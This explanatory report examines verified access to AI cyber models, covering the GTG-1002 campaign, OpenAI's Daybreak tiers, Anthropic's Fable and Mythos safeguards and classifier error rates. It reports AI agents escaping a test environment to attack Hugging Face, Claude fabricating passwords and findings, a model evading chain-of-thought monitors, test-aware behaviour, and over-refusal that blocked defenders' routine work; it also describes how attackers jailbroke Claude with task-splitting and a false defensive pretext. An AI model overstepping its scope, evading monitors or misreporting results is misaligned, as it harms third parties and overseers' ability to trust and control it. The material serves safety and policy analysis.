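The Zero Energy results suggest how much an AI model could help a candidate cheat on the OSCP exam. The network ran on Active Directory, as part of the exam does, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was well within the exam's limit of 23 hours and 45 minutes. The comparison is rough because AISI gave the model easier access than planned and checked only for a single password hash, while OffSec also marks a written report. Still, passing an unsupervised version of the exam would now be weak evidence that the candidate had done the work.

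An OSCP certificate shows what its holder could do without AI. That probably matters quite a lot even if testers use AI every day, because someone has to keep an agent away from systems the client hasn't authorised it to test, check whether its findings are real and explain them to the client. A tester who has never exploited a flaw unaided will struggle to verify an agent's reported exploit. But the exam doesn't directly test how well someone supervises an agent, so an employer who needs that skill should test it separately.

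### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a real spying operation that the company detected in mid-September. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said the attackers got into a small number of them.

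The human operators chose the targets and built a system that connected Claude to standard penetration testing tools. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless, and told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security company. Claude then mapped networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploit code, tried stolen passwords, and sorted the data it collected by likely intelligence value.

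Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Human operators stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting to exploitation or to decide what data to take. Claude also claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

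Outside experts questioned how much of this to believe. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses or file signatures that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Without them, outsiders could not easily confirm the account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Other critics pointed out that hackers had automated parts of their work for years and that the group relied mainly on ordinary open-source tools.

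The critics were right about the evidence. Anthropic didn't explain how it calculated the 80 to 90 per cent figure, and it had to correct its first account of how fast Claude sent requests. The report also recommended using AI for cyber defence, which Anthropic sells. But Anthropic, unlike outsiders, could see the group's requests, and it volunteered that its own product had been misused and had invented results.

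Even if the percentage is accurate, it measures the model's share of the work, not of the skill. Choosing the targets, building the system and recognising false results may have taken little of the total time, but a novice might have failed at any of them. GTG-1002 is therefore better evidence that a model can save skilled attackers labour than that it can replace their skill. In the 2026 range results, the Astra models completed a long attack with no human help, which makes Tentler's doubt harder to sustain for current models. Those results can't show what an earlier Claude model did in September 2025.

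## Access to AI models for verified users

The GTG-1002 operators told Claude that they were running defensive tests for a legitimate security company. Claude couldn't check the claim because it had only their messages as evidence. Under verified access, users prove their identity and purpose to the developer before they get a model that refuses fewer requests. By November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offered some form of verified access, though they chose their users in different ways.

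### Differential access

Differential access means shaping who can use an AI system's advanced cyber abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The term comes from the 2025 report discussed earlier, which describes approaches ranging from promoting access to denying it by default. Developers already had safeguards against some harmful requests, but according to the report, they considered how criminals might use an ability without systematically asking whether important defenders could use it safely.

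A developer that follows the report first assesses what the model can do, what it may soon be able to do, and what customers could add by training it further or connecting it to other software. Next, the developer sets a goal, such as reducing the number of flaws in widely used open-source libraries. It uses the goal to identify which defenders to consider, in this case the people who write those libraries and the researchers who study them. It then rates each group on how securely the group could use the model and how much other people depend on the group. Finally, it decides how open to make access and works out the organisational and technical details.

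A developer can give one organisation access to a model and deny it to another, because the decision depends on the defender as well as the model. A security company that protects thousands of customers does well on both ratings. A hospital may do well only on importance, since it may have nobody who can run the model safely. The report suggests reaching such organisations through companies that provide security for others. In its most restrictive example, a government or other operator keeps the model to itself and carries out simulated attacks for other organisations as a service. The hospital then learns about its own weaknesses without getting a tool that could find weaknesses in other organisations.

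According to the report, each approach has drawbacks. Managed access is harder to administer, may need new technical controls, and can slow adoption. Denying access by default gives up much of the defensive benefit. No access rule can stop an adversary from using an open-weight model that is only slightly less capable. The report offers considerations instead of fixed thresholds, so two developers could follow it carefully and still make different decisions about the same model.

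### How OpenAI's programme grew

OpenAI planned a "trusted access" programme after its models improved quickly at capture-the-flag tasks. IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle* reports that the success rate rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and that OpenAI decided to plan as if future models could support very capable attacks. The programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, opened in February 2026.

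At the end of April OpenAI widened the programme and announced a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. This followed Anthropic's introduction of Claude Mythos Preview (Çelebi, *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber*, 2026). OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders had the same model with fewer refusals for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. A smaller group had GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing and red teaming.

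In June OpenAI let approved security companies use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in products and services for their own customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). On 10 August it divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for testers and researchers who write exploits. At the time many defenders faced high refusal rates from all the leading models, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports.

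From the start, Blue approval made almost no difference to the riskiest requests, while Red approval gave customers a model that completed most of them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red customers could use, completed 95.0 per cent.

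OpenAI added another access level on 5 November with GPT-6 Cyber, offered first to selected Red customers. Shao reports that the company planned to admit all Red customers over the following weeks. In late November, organisations still needed separate approval for the model, and OpenAI described the levels as follows.

| Level | Who can have it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Nothing beyond the general models with their usual safeguards |
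| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6 Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, including GPT-6 Astra, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Daybreak Red with model approval | Selected Red organisations | Use of GPT-6 Cyber |

In August, OpenAI announced both tiers for approved individuals and organisations. By November, individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few had Red access as an exception. Blue users got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but faced the standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI said it was working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users.

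OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The first users of GPT-6 Cyber were a much smaller group. Enter.co's *GPT-6 Cyber* lists Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Perplexity and Mozilla among them.

### An exploit request at three levels of access

In May, OpenAI illustrated its access levels with examples that included a user's request for an exploit demonstrating a publicly known vulnerability. GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards refused and offered safer help, such as a program that checks whether a system runs an affected version. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

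The user then asked to test the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 refused even with trusted access, and offered to help find and update exposed systems that the user's organisation owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack on the live address and reported that the exploit had worked against a local test server.

Ordinary users therefore couldn't get the exploit, and most verified users couldn't get help using it outside a laboratory. Running it on a live system matters more to potential victims, but the request included no evidence that the website's owner had agreed. GPT-5.5-Cyber's answer is reasonable only if OpenAI's checks on the customer can replace that evidence.

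OpenAI picked these examples for an announcement, so they are better evidence of what it intended than of how consistently the models behaved. In August it published another example, in which a user asked for a tool to bypass a protection for stored passwords on a Mac. GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied the tool, but GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, even though both were available in the Red tier. Approval for a tier therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will fulfill a request.

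### Joining and using Daybreak

Individuals and organisations apply to Daybreak through separate forms. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, its security skills, the defensive work they want to do and the account they plan to use. Individuals must be at least 18 and have a suitable paid plan. Neither payment nor a commercial contract guarantees admission. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. The last criterion favours defenders whose work protects other people, which is close to what the 2025 report recommended.

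An individual must secure their account before OpenAI checks their identity. They must register at least two sign-in methods, including a physical security key that follows the FIDO2 standard. The key responds only to the genuine site, so a fake login page can't collect anything a thief could reuse. OpenAI then disables passwords, email and text-message codes, and ordinary account recovery. A user who loses every key and recovery code may never get back into the account. This is harsh, but easy recovery would give thieves a way around the key.

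Organisations follow their own procedure. In May, OpenAI let them attest that their employees already used phishing-resistant sign-in, so OpenAI relies on each organisation to describe its security truthfully.

After approval, an organisation must still switch Daybreak on for particular employees or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, users must then turn on a control that is off by default. Software that sends requests directly to older models can get the organisation's highest approved tier automatically, but for models from GPT-6.1 Terra onwards it must request the tier explicitly. This makes it harder to run a routine programming job with reduced safeguards by mistake.

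By default, software that uses Daybreak Red's models must also connect from internet addresses on an approved list, according to IT-Administrator's *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd*. A stolen access key is therefore not enough on its own to use the models.

Monitoring conflicts with customers' need for secrecy. A security company's requests may describe flaws that its client hasn't yet fixed, so the company may not want OpenAI to keep those requests. But OpenAI can't check requests for misuse after deleting them. Daybreak doesn't include Zero Data Retention, an agreement that OpenAI will keep no data. Customers who have that agreement must usually also accept Private Safety Processing. IT-Administrator describes this as automated checks on encrypted logs of prompts and answers, which stay in the customer's own storage for 30 days and which OpenAI's employees can't read. The Vanguard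 USA reports that customers can separately opt out of having OpenAI train future models on their Daybreak use.

OpenAI still blocks some requests from approved users. In May these included requests to steal login details, deploy malware and exploit third parties' systems. The company added protections for industrial equipment to GPT-6 Cyber after tests with the security company Dragos on a mock power plant. IT-Administrator reports that OpenAI doesn't aim to block every harmful request in this area, because that would also stop legitimate work.

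Users can lose access without misusing it. Individuals who joined before OpenAI required hardware keys had until 1 October 2026 to comply, a month later than OpenAI first announced. OpenAI can also retire a model for everyone, and it plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027.

### Invitations from Anthropic and vetting at Google

Anthropic first shared Claude Mythos Preview by invitation, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the device makers Apple and NVIDIA, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. At launch, Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

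Glasswing's published admission test is therefore whether an organisation looks after software that many people rely on, which is where the 2025 report suggests developers start. Anthropic also encouraged participants to use the model by committing up to $100 million in credits towards their bills. Participants could access the model through Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

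Access by invitation almost rules out anonymous misuse, because Anthropic knows which organisations it invited. It does less to prevent misuse through stolen accounts or by dishonest employees, who are a bigger worry at a company with tens of thousands of staff than at a small consultancy. Qualified researchers Anthropic hasn't heard of also have no obvious way to get an invitation, but they can apply to its separate Cyber Verification Program.

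Google offers vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon, its most advanced model, through its Fairwind Program. According to Shao, these users get the model without cyber guardrails. If Google has removed all the filters that refuse cyber requests, its vetting matters even more than OpenAI's, because OpenAI still blocks some requests from Red customers. Google could still monitor what users do after removing the filters.

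Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are among both Glasswing's launch partners and GPT-6 Cyber's first users. Such overlap is likely when developers look for defenders who protect many customers, so separate programmes may reach some of the same organisations.

### Matching controls to threats

A control that works well against one kind of misuse may do nothing against another. The table uses Daybreak's controls because OpenAI has published the most detailed rules.

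| Threat | Main controls | How misuse could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous misuse | Identity checks and review of applications | A criminal applies under their real name |
| Stolen account | Hardware keys and approved internet addresses | Malware takes over a computer on which the user has already signed in |
| Dishonest insider | Access limited to named employees and projects, with monitoring | An employee who needs access for their job abuses it |
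| Resale | A ban on sharing, plus approved internet addresses | A customer passes outsiders' requests through its own server |
| Attacks on systems the user doesn't own | Legal promises and monitoring of what the agent does | A user falsely claims to have the owner's permission |

A company might resell its access unintentionally by connecting its approved account to a public chatbot. Anyone who used the chatbot could then get fewer refusals, even though OpenAI had checked only the company. OpenAI therefore bans Daybreak from any service that outsiders use and tells customers to keep it in internal projects.

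That ban would be awkward for security companies, because their business is serving outsiders. Their employees may use Daybreak on a client's system if the client has authorised the test, but they can't give the client access. Companies that want to build the models into a service must join the separate partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says this lets organisations benefit without running their own specialised AI programmes, under safeguards that vary with the work. A hospital with no AI specialists could benefit this way if it can afford the service.

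False claims of permission are the hardest problem in the table, because OpenAI usually can't see the contract that makes an attack legal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the company monitors for actions outside the user's authorisation. This monitoring requires someone to tell the system what the authorisation covers, and a dishonest user can lie about it.

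A developer could require users to prove that they control each target. For example, it might give the user a code to place on a website, which normally only someone who controls the site can do. This would be practical for public websites but would work less well for a factory controller with no public address, and it makes little sense for a researcher studying a downloaded copy of an open-source program. A developer could require proof only for attacks on live public systems and exempt laboratory work.

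### Approved users and agents that overstep

An honest, authorized user can still cause harm if the model goes beyond the task. This happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when its agents broke out of an internal test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Better checks on customers wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber wasn't involved in the attack. In August, the company acknowledged that reduced safeguards add risk from both misuse and misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developer didn't intend.

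OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* reports that the company trained the model to stay "within the scope that researchers set". OpenAI measured this with ExploitGym Honeypot, a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. The agent has to exploit one target, but the testers also place easily attacked services nearby, such as a store of software packages. The agent passes if it leaves those services alone.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber passed 99.93 per cent of the time, compared with 94.49 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the safety instructions that OpenAI uses in deployment, GPT-6 Cyber passed every time.

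GPT-5.6-Cyber failed about 55 times per 1,000 runs, and GPT-6 Cyber failed less than once per 1,000. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure passes 50 per cent after 13 runs with the older model and after about 1,000 with the newer one. The lower rate is a large gain for a small team, but a company that runs thousands of agents without the safety instructions should still expect some to overstep. Real work may also present fewer occasions to overstep than a test designed to create them, or occasions that the test's designers didn't think of.

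The perfect score with instructions doesn't show that failures are impossible either. If the test had 1,000 runs and the model's true failure rate were one in 1,000 (both invented numbers), the model would still get a perfect score more than a third of the time.

A bigger reason for caution is that the test may have been familiar to the model. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, which also inspired the test. A model can learn to avoid one kind of bait without learning to respect boundaries in general. It may also behave better when it recognises a test. Enter.co reports that Fouad Matin, who leads OpenAI's preparations for cyber risks, told journalists that this remained a concern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the general model on which GPT-6 Cyber is based, states in its change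 log that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

A model that always stays within the scope its user sets protects only people outside that scope. If a user falsely claims permission to test a water company, the model will attack the company. Staying within scope therefore makes it safer to give honest users access, but the developer still needs identity checks and monitoring to deal with dishonest ones.

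Customers can add their own limits on the agent. OpenAI advises them to run it in an isolated environment, specify which systems it may access, and have people oversee risky work. In August it strongly encouraged Codex users to turn on automatic review, which checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen and can block destructive ones. Most of this was advice, so the protection depends on customers knowing how to follow it.

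### Identity and purpose without an exam

OffSec checks candidates' identity and tests their skill in an exam. OpenAI's Daybreak checks identity and asks about purpose, but its steps for individuals don't include a practical exam. Organisations may have to describe their security skills, which is easier than demonstrating them. OpenAI checks identity before it reduces any refusals, whereas OffSec usually checks it only after teaching the course.

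A stated purpose is still weak evidence, since a criminal can easily describe a plausible defensive project. But OpenAI, unlike OffSec, can compare the description with what the user later does. If someone applies to review their company's code and then asks for help with a stranger's network, OpenAI has a reason to investigate.

Verifying users without testing their skill creates a different risk. An unskilled user may set the wrong scope, fail to notice that an agent has gone out of scope, or run an exploit on a live system without realising that the system could crash. These mistakes mattered less when an unskilled person couldn't have produced a working exploit. A developer could accept a certificate such as the OSCP as evidence of competence for its most permissive tier, where customers attack live systems.

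Requiring the same long hacking exam for the defensive tier would exclude many people the programme ought to help, such as a technician at a small water company who has good reason to ask a model which equipment needs an urgent patch. It would be more useful to test whether applicants can set an agent's limits and recognise a false result.

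## One model offered with different safeguards

Verified access works only if a developer can give one customer a model's full offensive skill while withholding it from another customer who uses the same model.

The argument that this is possible for a hosted model has four premises:

- One set of weights can serve several groups of users under different rules.
- Safeguards can tell harmful requests from legitimate ones.
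- Safeguards keep working when people try to get around them.
- The developer controls every copy of the model.

If one set of weights can't serve everyone, the developer can train and run a second model, which costs money but keeps the arrangement intact. Losing control of a copy of the weights is much worse, because whoever has it can ignore the safeguards. The two premises about safeguards are only partly true, and most of the disagreement is about how true they are.

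### Fable, Mythos and the settings of Astra

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, describing them as the same underlying model and charging the same price for both. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5 and at first offered it only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

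Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and stop the main model from responding. When a classifier flagged a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and Anthropic told the user, so users still got help when a classifier flagged a harmless request. Anthropic said this switch happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

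Anthropic also ran Fable 5 on offensive cyber tasks with the fallback to Opus switched off. The classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. These tests didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards, so they show only that Anthropic could withhold the skill from someone who asked for it directly.

Later versions kept the same arrangement. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes the company calling the two September releases "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations at launch. The 5.2 versions, released in November, also share a model.

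Anthropic can also restrict the task instead of the user. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the verification programme. Claude Security scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether the customer fixes them. This presumably lets customers use the model to find flaws but not to attack a live network. A customer could still scan a widely used library and keep the results for an attack, but Claude Security offers an attacker much less than open-ended access to Mythos would.

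By late November, ordinary and Daybreak Blue customers got GPT-6 Astra with its usual safeguards, while approved Daybreak Red customers got it with fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes a stricter setting for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can extend the model's refusals to a broader range of dual-use requests.

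This was harder with GPT-5.6 Sol, because system-level safeguards screened requests from outside the model and Sol's own training also made it refuse. In August, Daybreak Blue access removed the outside screening, but Sol still completed hardly any of the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced cyber work, so almost all the remaining refusals came from Sol itself. A developer can't switch off a trained refusal for one customer, as it can an outside filter, unless it has also trained in a way to adjust the refusal. OpenAI instead trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

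### Permission and skill

A special cyber model may refuse less than the general model, or it may be better at the work. If it is only more permissive, withholding it denies users permission to use a skill the general model already has. If it is also more skilled, the developer has created a new capability and has another set of weights to protect.

In May, OpenAI described its preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber as "primarily trained to be more permissive" and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* called the preview less restricted but no smarter. The full version, released in June, was also more skilled. On ExploitGym, the test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, it scored 39.5 per cent against 25.95 per cent for GPT-5.5, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos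 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to accept more security requests and to be better at security work, with mixed results. It completed nearly all the advanced requests, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 per cent. It also beat Sol on ExploitGym and on a test of finding unknown vulnerabilities. But Sol did better on ExploitBench within the standard 300 turns, and on a test that also graded written vulnerability reports. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost marks on the second test because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* says GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed OpenAI's other models on all tasks, which doesn't match OpenAI's account.

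The gain from specialised training is clearer in the next pair of models. The general models' scores come from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, and the specialised models' scores come from Help Net Security.

| Model | Type | ExploitGym score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Specialised | 32.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 42.4% |
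| GPT-6 Cyber | Specialised | 48.5% |

These scores don't include GPT-5.5-Cyber's June result of 39.5 per cent, because OpenAI had moved ExploitGym to a new internal set-up by August. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1 per cent in the new set-up, which was higher than GPT-5.5-Cyber's score there.

A model that refuses a benchmark task fails it, so a low score can reflect refusals as well as a lack of skill. In a post quoted by The Vanguard USA, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra didn't refuse. At least some of its lead therefore comes from skill. Anthropic dealt with this problem by switching off Opus 5.5's safeguards before comparing it with Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3 per cent.

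In the table, GPT-6 Cyber is about 6 points ahead of Astra, but Astra is about 10 points ahead of the previous specialised model. Irregular's tests on real systems also showed a large improvement from Sol to Astra. Most of GPT-6 Cyber's skill therefore probably comes from the general model it is based on. Limiting GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers denies the public the skill added by its special training, but OpenAI must rely on safeguards to prevent misuse of the rest.

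### Why requests are hard to sort

The maintainer of some server code and an attacker who has noticed it running on a company's website may both ask a model to find a flaw in the code and write an exploit. The text of the request doesn't show what the user intends or who owns the eventual target.

A classifier can look at the rest of the conversation, but an attacker can lie there too, as the GTG-1002 operators did when they claimed to work for a security company. A legitimate tester may reveal very little because the client contract is confidential.

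Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company handled this uncertainty. It considered requests to find vulnerabilities ambiguous and requests to build exploit chains harmful, and set Fable 5's classifiers to block both. It also blocked requests that had only a small chance of being harmful, a "safety margin" much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic accepted that this would frustrate some users so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

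Even an accurate filter can block mostly legitimate work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send 1,000,000 security requests and 1,000 of them are malicious. A filter catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the other 999,000:

$$\text{malicious requests stopped} = 0.95 \times 1{,}000 = 950$$

$$\text{legitimate requests blocked} = 0.02 \times 999{,}000 = 19{,}980$$

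$$\text{malicious share of blocked requests} = \frac{950}{950 + 19{,}980} \approx 4.5\%$$

The filter misses 50 malicious requests. For every malicious request it stops, it also blocks about 21 legitimate ones, because malicious requests are so rare that even a small error rate among legitimate requests leads to many wrong blocks. A block is therefore weak evidence that a user is an attacker, and a developer that banned everyone whose request was blocked would mostly ban legitimate users.

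Defenders have complained about such mistakes. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models during the attack on their company. A wrongly blocked request is especially harmful during an attack, when the defender may not have time to apply for better access.

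Too many blocks can also drive customers away. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions. Anthropic said that with Fable 5.1 some users could see roughly 60 per cent fewer cyber interventions per session. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 60 per cent fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1.

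If the filter in the example made 60 per cent fewer blocks and still stopped 950 malicious requests, it would block 8,372 requests. About 11 per cent of those would be malicious, and the rest would be blocked by mistake. A developer can also reduce blocks by letting more dangerous requests through. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of its predecessor, but the fall in blocks alone doesn't establish that.

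### How verified identity changes the sum

Verification lets a developer use different filters for groups with different shares of malicious requests. In the same example, suppose verified users send 400,000 of the requests, including 20 malicious ones. The developer keeps the original filter for everyone else and gives verified users a looser one that catches half of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the legitimate ones.

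| Users | Malicious requests | Stopped | Missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 20 | 10 | 10 | 400 |
| Everyone else | 980 | 931 | 49 | 11,980 |
| Total | 1,000 | 941 | 59 | 12,380 |

The developer now blocks 7,600 fewer legitimate requests and misses nine more malicious ones. That could be a good tradeoff, although each malicious request missed among verified users may do more damage because the model will do more for them. If the developer discovers the misuse later, it will at least know which user to investigate.

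The result depends heavily on how well the developer vets users and protects their accounts. Suppose attackers steal or fraudulently obtain verified accounts, and 200 of the 980 malicious requests from other users now come from those accounts. The looser filter would miss 110 of the 220 malicious requests in the verified group, and the original filter would miss 39 of the rest. The total would be 149, about three times as many as if the original filter applied to everyone.

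In May, OpenAI said that broader access would require more confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Identity checks, such as asking for a passport, help only with the first of these.

### Safeguards under deliberate attack

A motivated attacker will keep trying after a request is blocked, but the filter example includes only one attempt per malicious user. Researchers have found ways past the safeguards of leading models, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspects that no developer can currently prevent this completely.

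Repeated attempts can defeat a filter even if its miss rate is small. If a filter misses 5 per cent of malicious requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has about a 64 per cent chance of getting through at least once. If an attack needs five successful requests in a row and the attacker gets only one try at each, the chance falls to about three in ten million. Real attempts aren't independent, though, because someone who gets through once has learned something about how to do it again.

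Failed attempts also give the developer evidence. Anthropic requires data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be kept for 30 days, partly so it can find attacks spread over many requests. For the 5.2 versions, it is testing a system that monitors data in the customer's own storage, which can be used even when Anthropic has agreed to keep no data itself. Monitoring can limit the damage even if it doesn't stop the first harmful answer, as long as the developer acts before the attacker has everything they need.

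Some jailbreaks, or ways of bypassing a model's safeguards, give an attacker more than others. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviours. Before launch, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty for Fable 5's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Fable 5 complied with none of another outside tester's harmful single-turn requests, but an attacker can continue the conversation after a refusal.

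OpenAI says Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than Sol, including over longer tasks. Astra also violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. But OpenAI found that, when testers pushed it to, Astra could sometimes evade monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This is a reason not to rely on a single monitor, especially one that depends on the model revealing its reasoning.

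### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive took effect immediately and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

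According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company later said the directive came after officials learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code that demonstrated an exploit.

Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had given access to routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked only as a precaution.

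If that is right, this bypass had almost no marginal effect, and withdrawing the model from everyone was a very strong response. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new frontier model releases. But the account of the evidence is Anthropic's own, and the company had a large commercial interest in the outcome. Officials who had just learned of the bypass may also have been unable to tell quickly whether it was narrow or the first sign of a broader problem.

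The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, about 18 days after suspending it. The approved organisations regained Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, before the public regained Fable 5. That order makes sense if the main concern is who uses the models.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. But it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, a kind of mistake Anthropic had been trying to reduce. The company says CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

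Afterwards, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale rates each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could obtain it. The first criterion applies marginal reasoning to jailbreaks. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on that criterion, while a universal jailbreak of the same model could score high.

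### Control of every copy

All of this assumes that people can reach the model only through a service its developer controls. Classifiers and account checks run outside the model, so a stolen copy of the weights would not include them. The copy would keep any refusal behavior trained into the weights, but whoever held it could try to train that behavior away.

A developer has to protect the copy customers use, test versions, copies saved during training (checkpoints), and any copies hosted by cloud companies. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of model weights for work on Astra and other cyber models. OpenAI also encrypts Astra's checkpoints. These measures make theft harder, but customers and other outsiders have little way to check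 that no copy has leaked.

The suspension of Fable 5 is good evidence that a developer can control a hosted model while it has the only copies. Anthropic withdrew a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, then restored it when the controls ended.

Fable 5 was just as capable after Anthropic suspended it, and the company still had the weights, so it could offer the same skill again without training another model. Mathur reports that AISI similarly separates the Astra models' capability from the safeguards around them. AISI attributes their success in Zero Energy to inherent capability, but says that real attackers would also have to deal with safeguards and monitoring. Those barriers control what people can do through OpenAI's service, but anyone who can run the weights without the safeguards can still use the skill.

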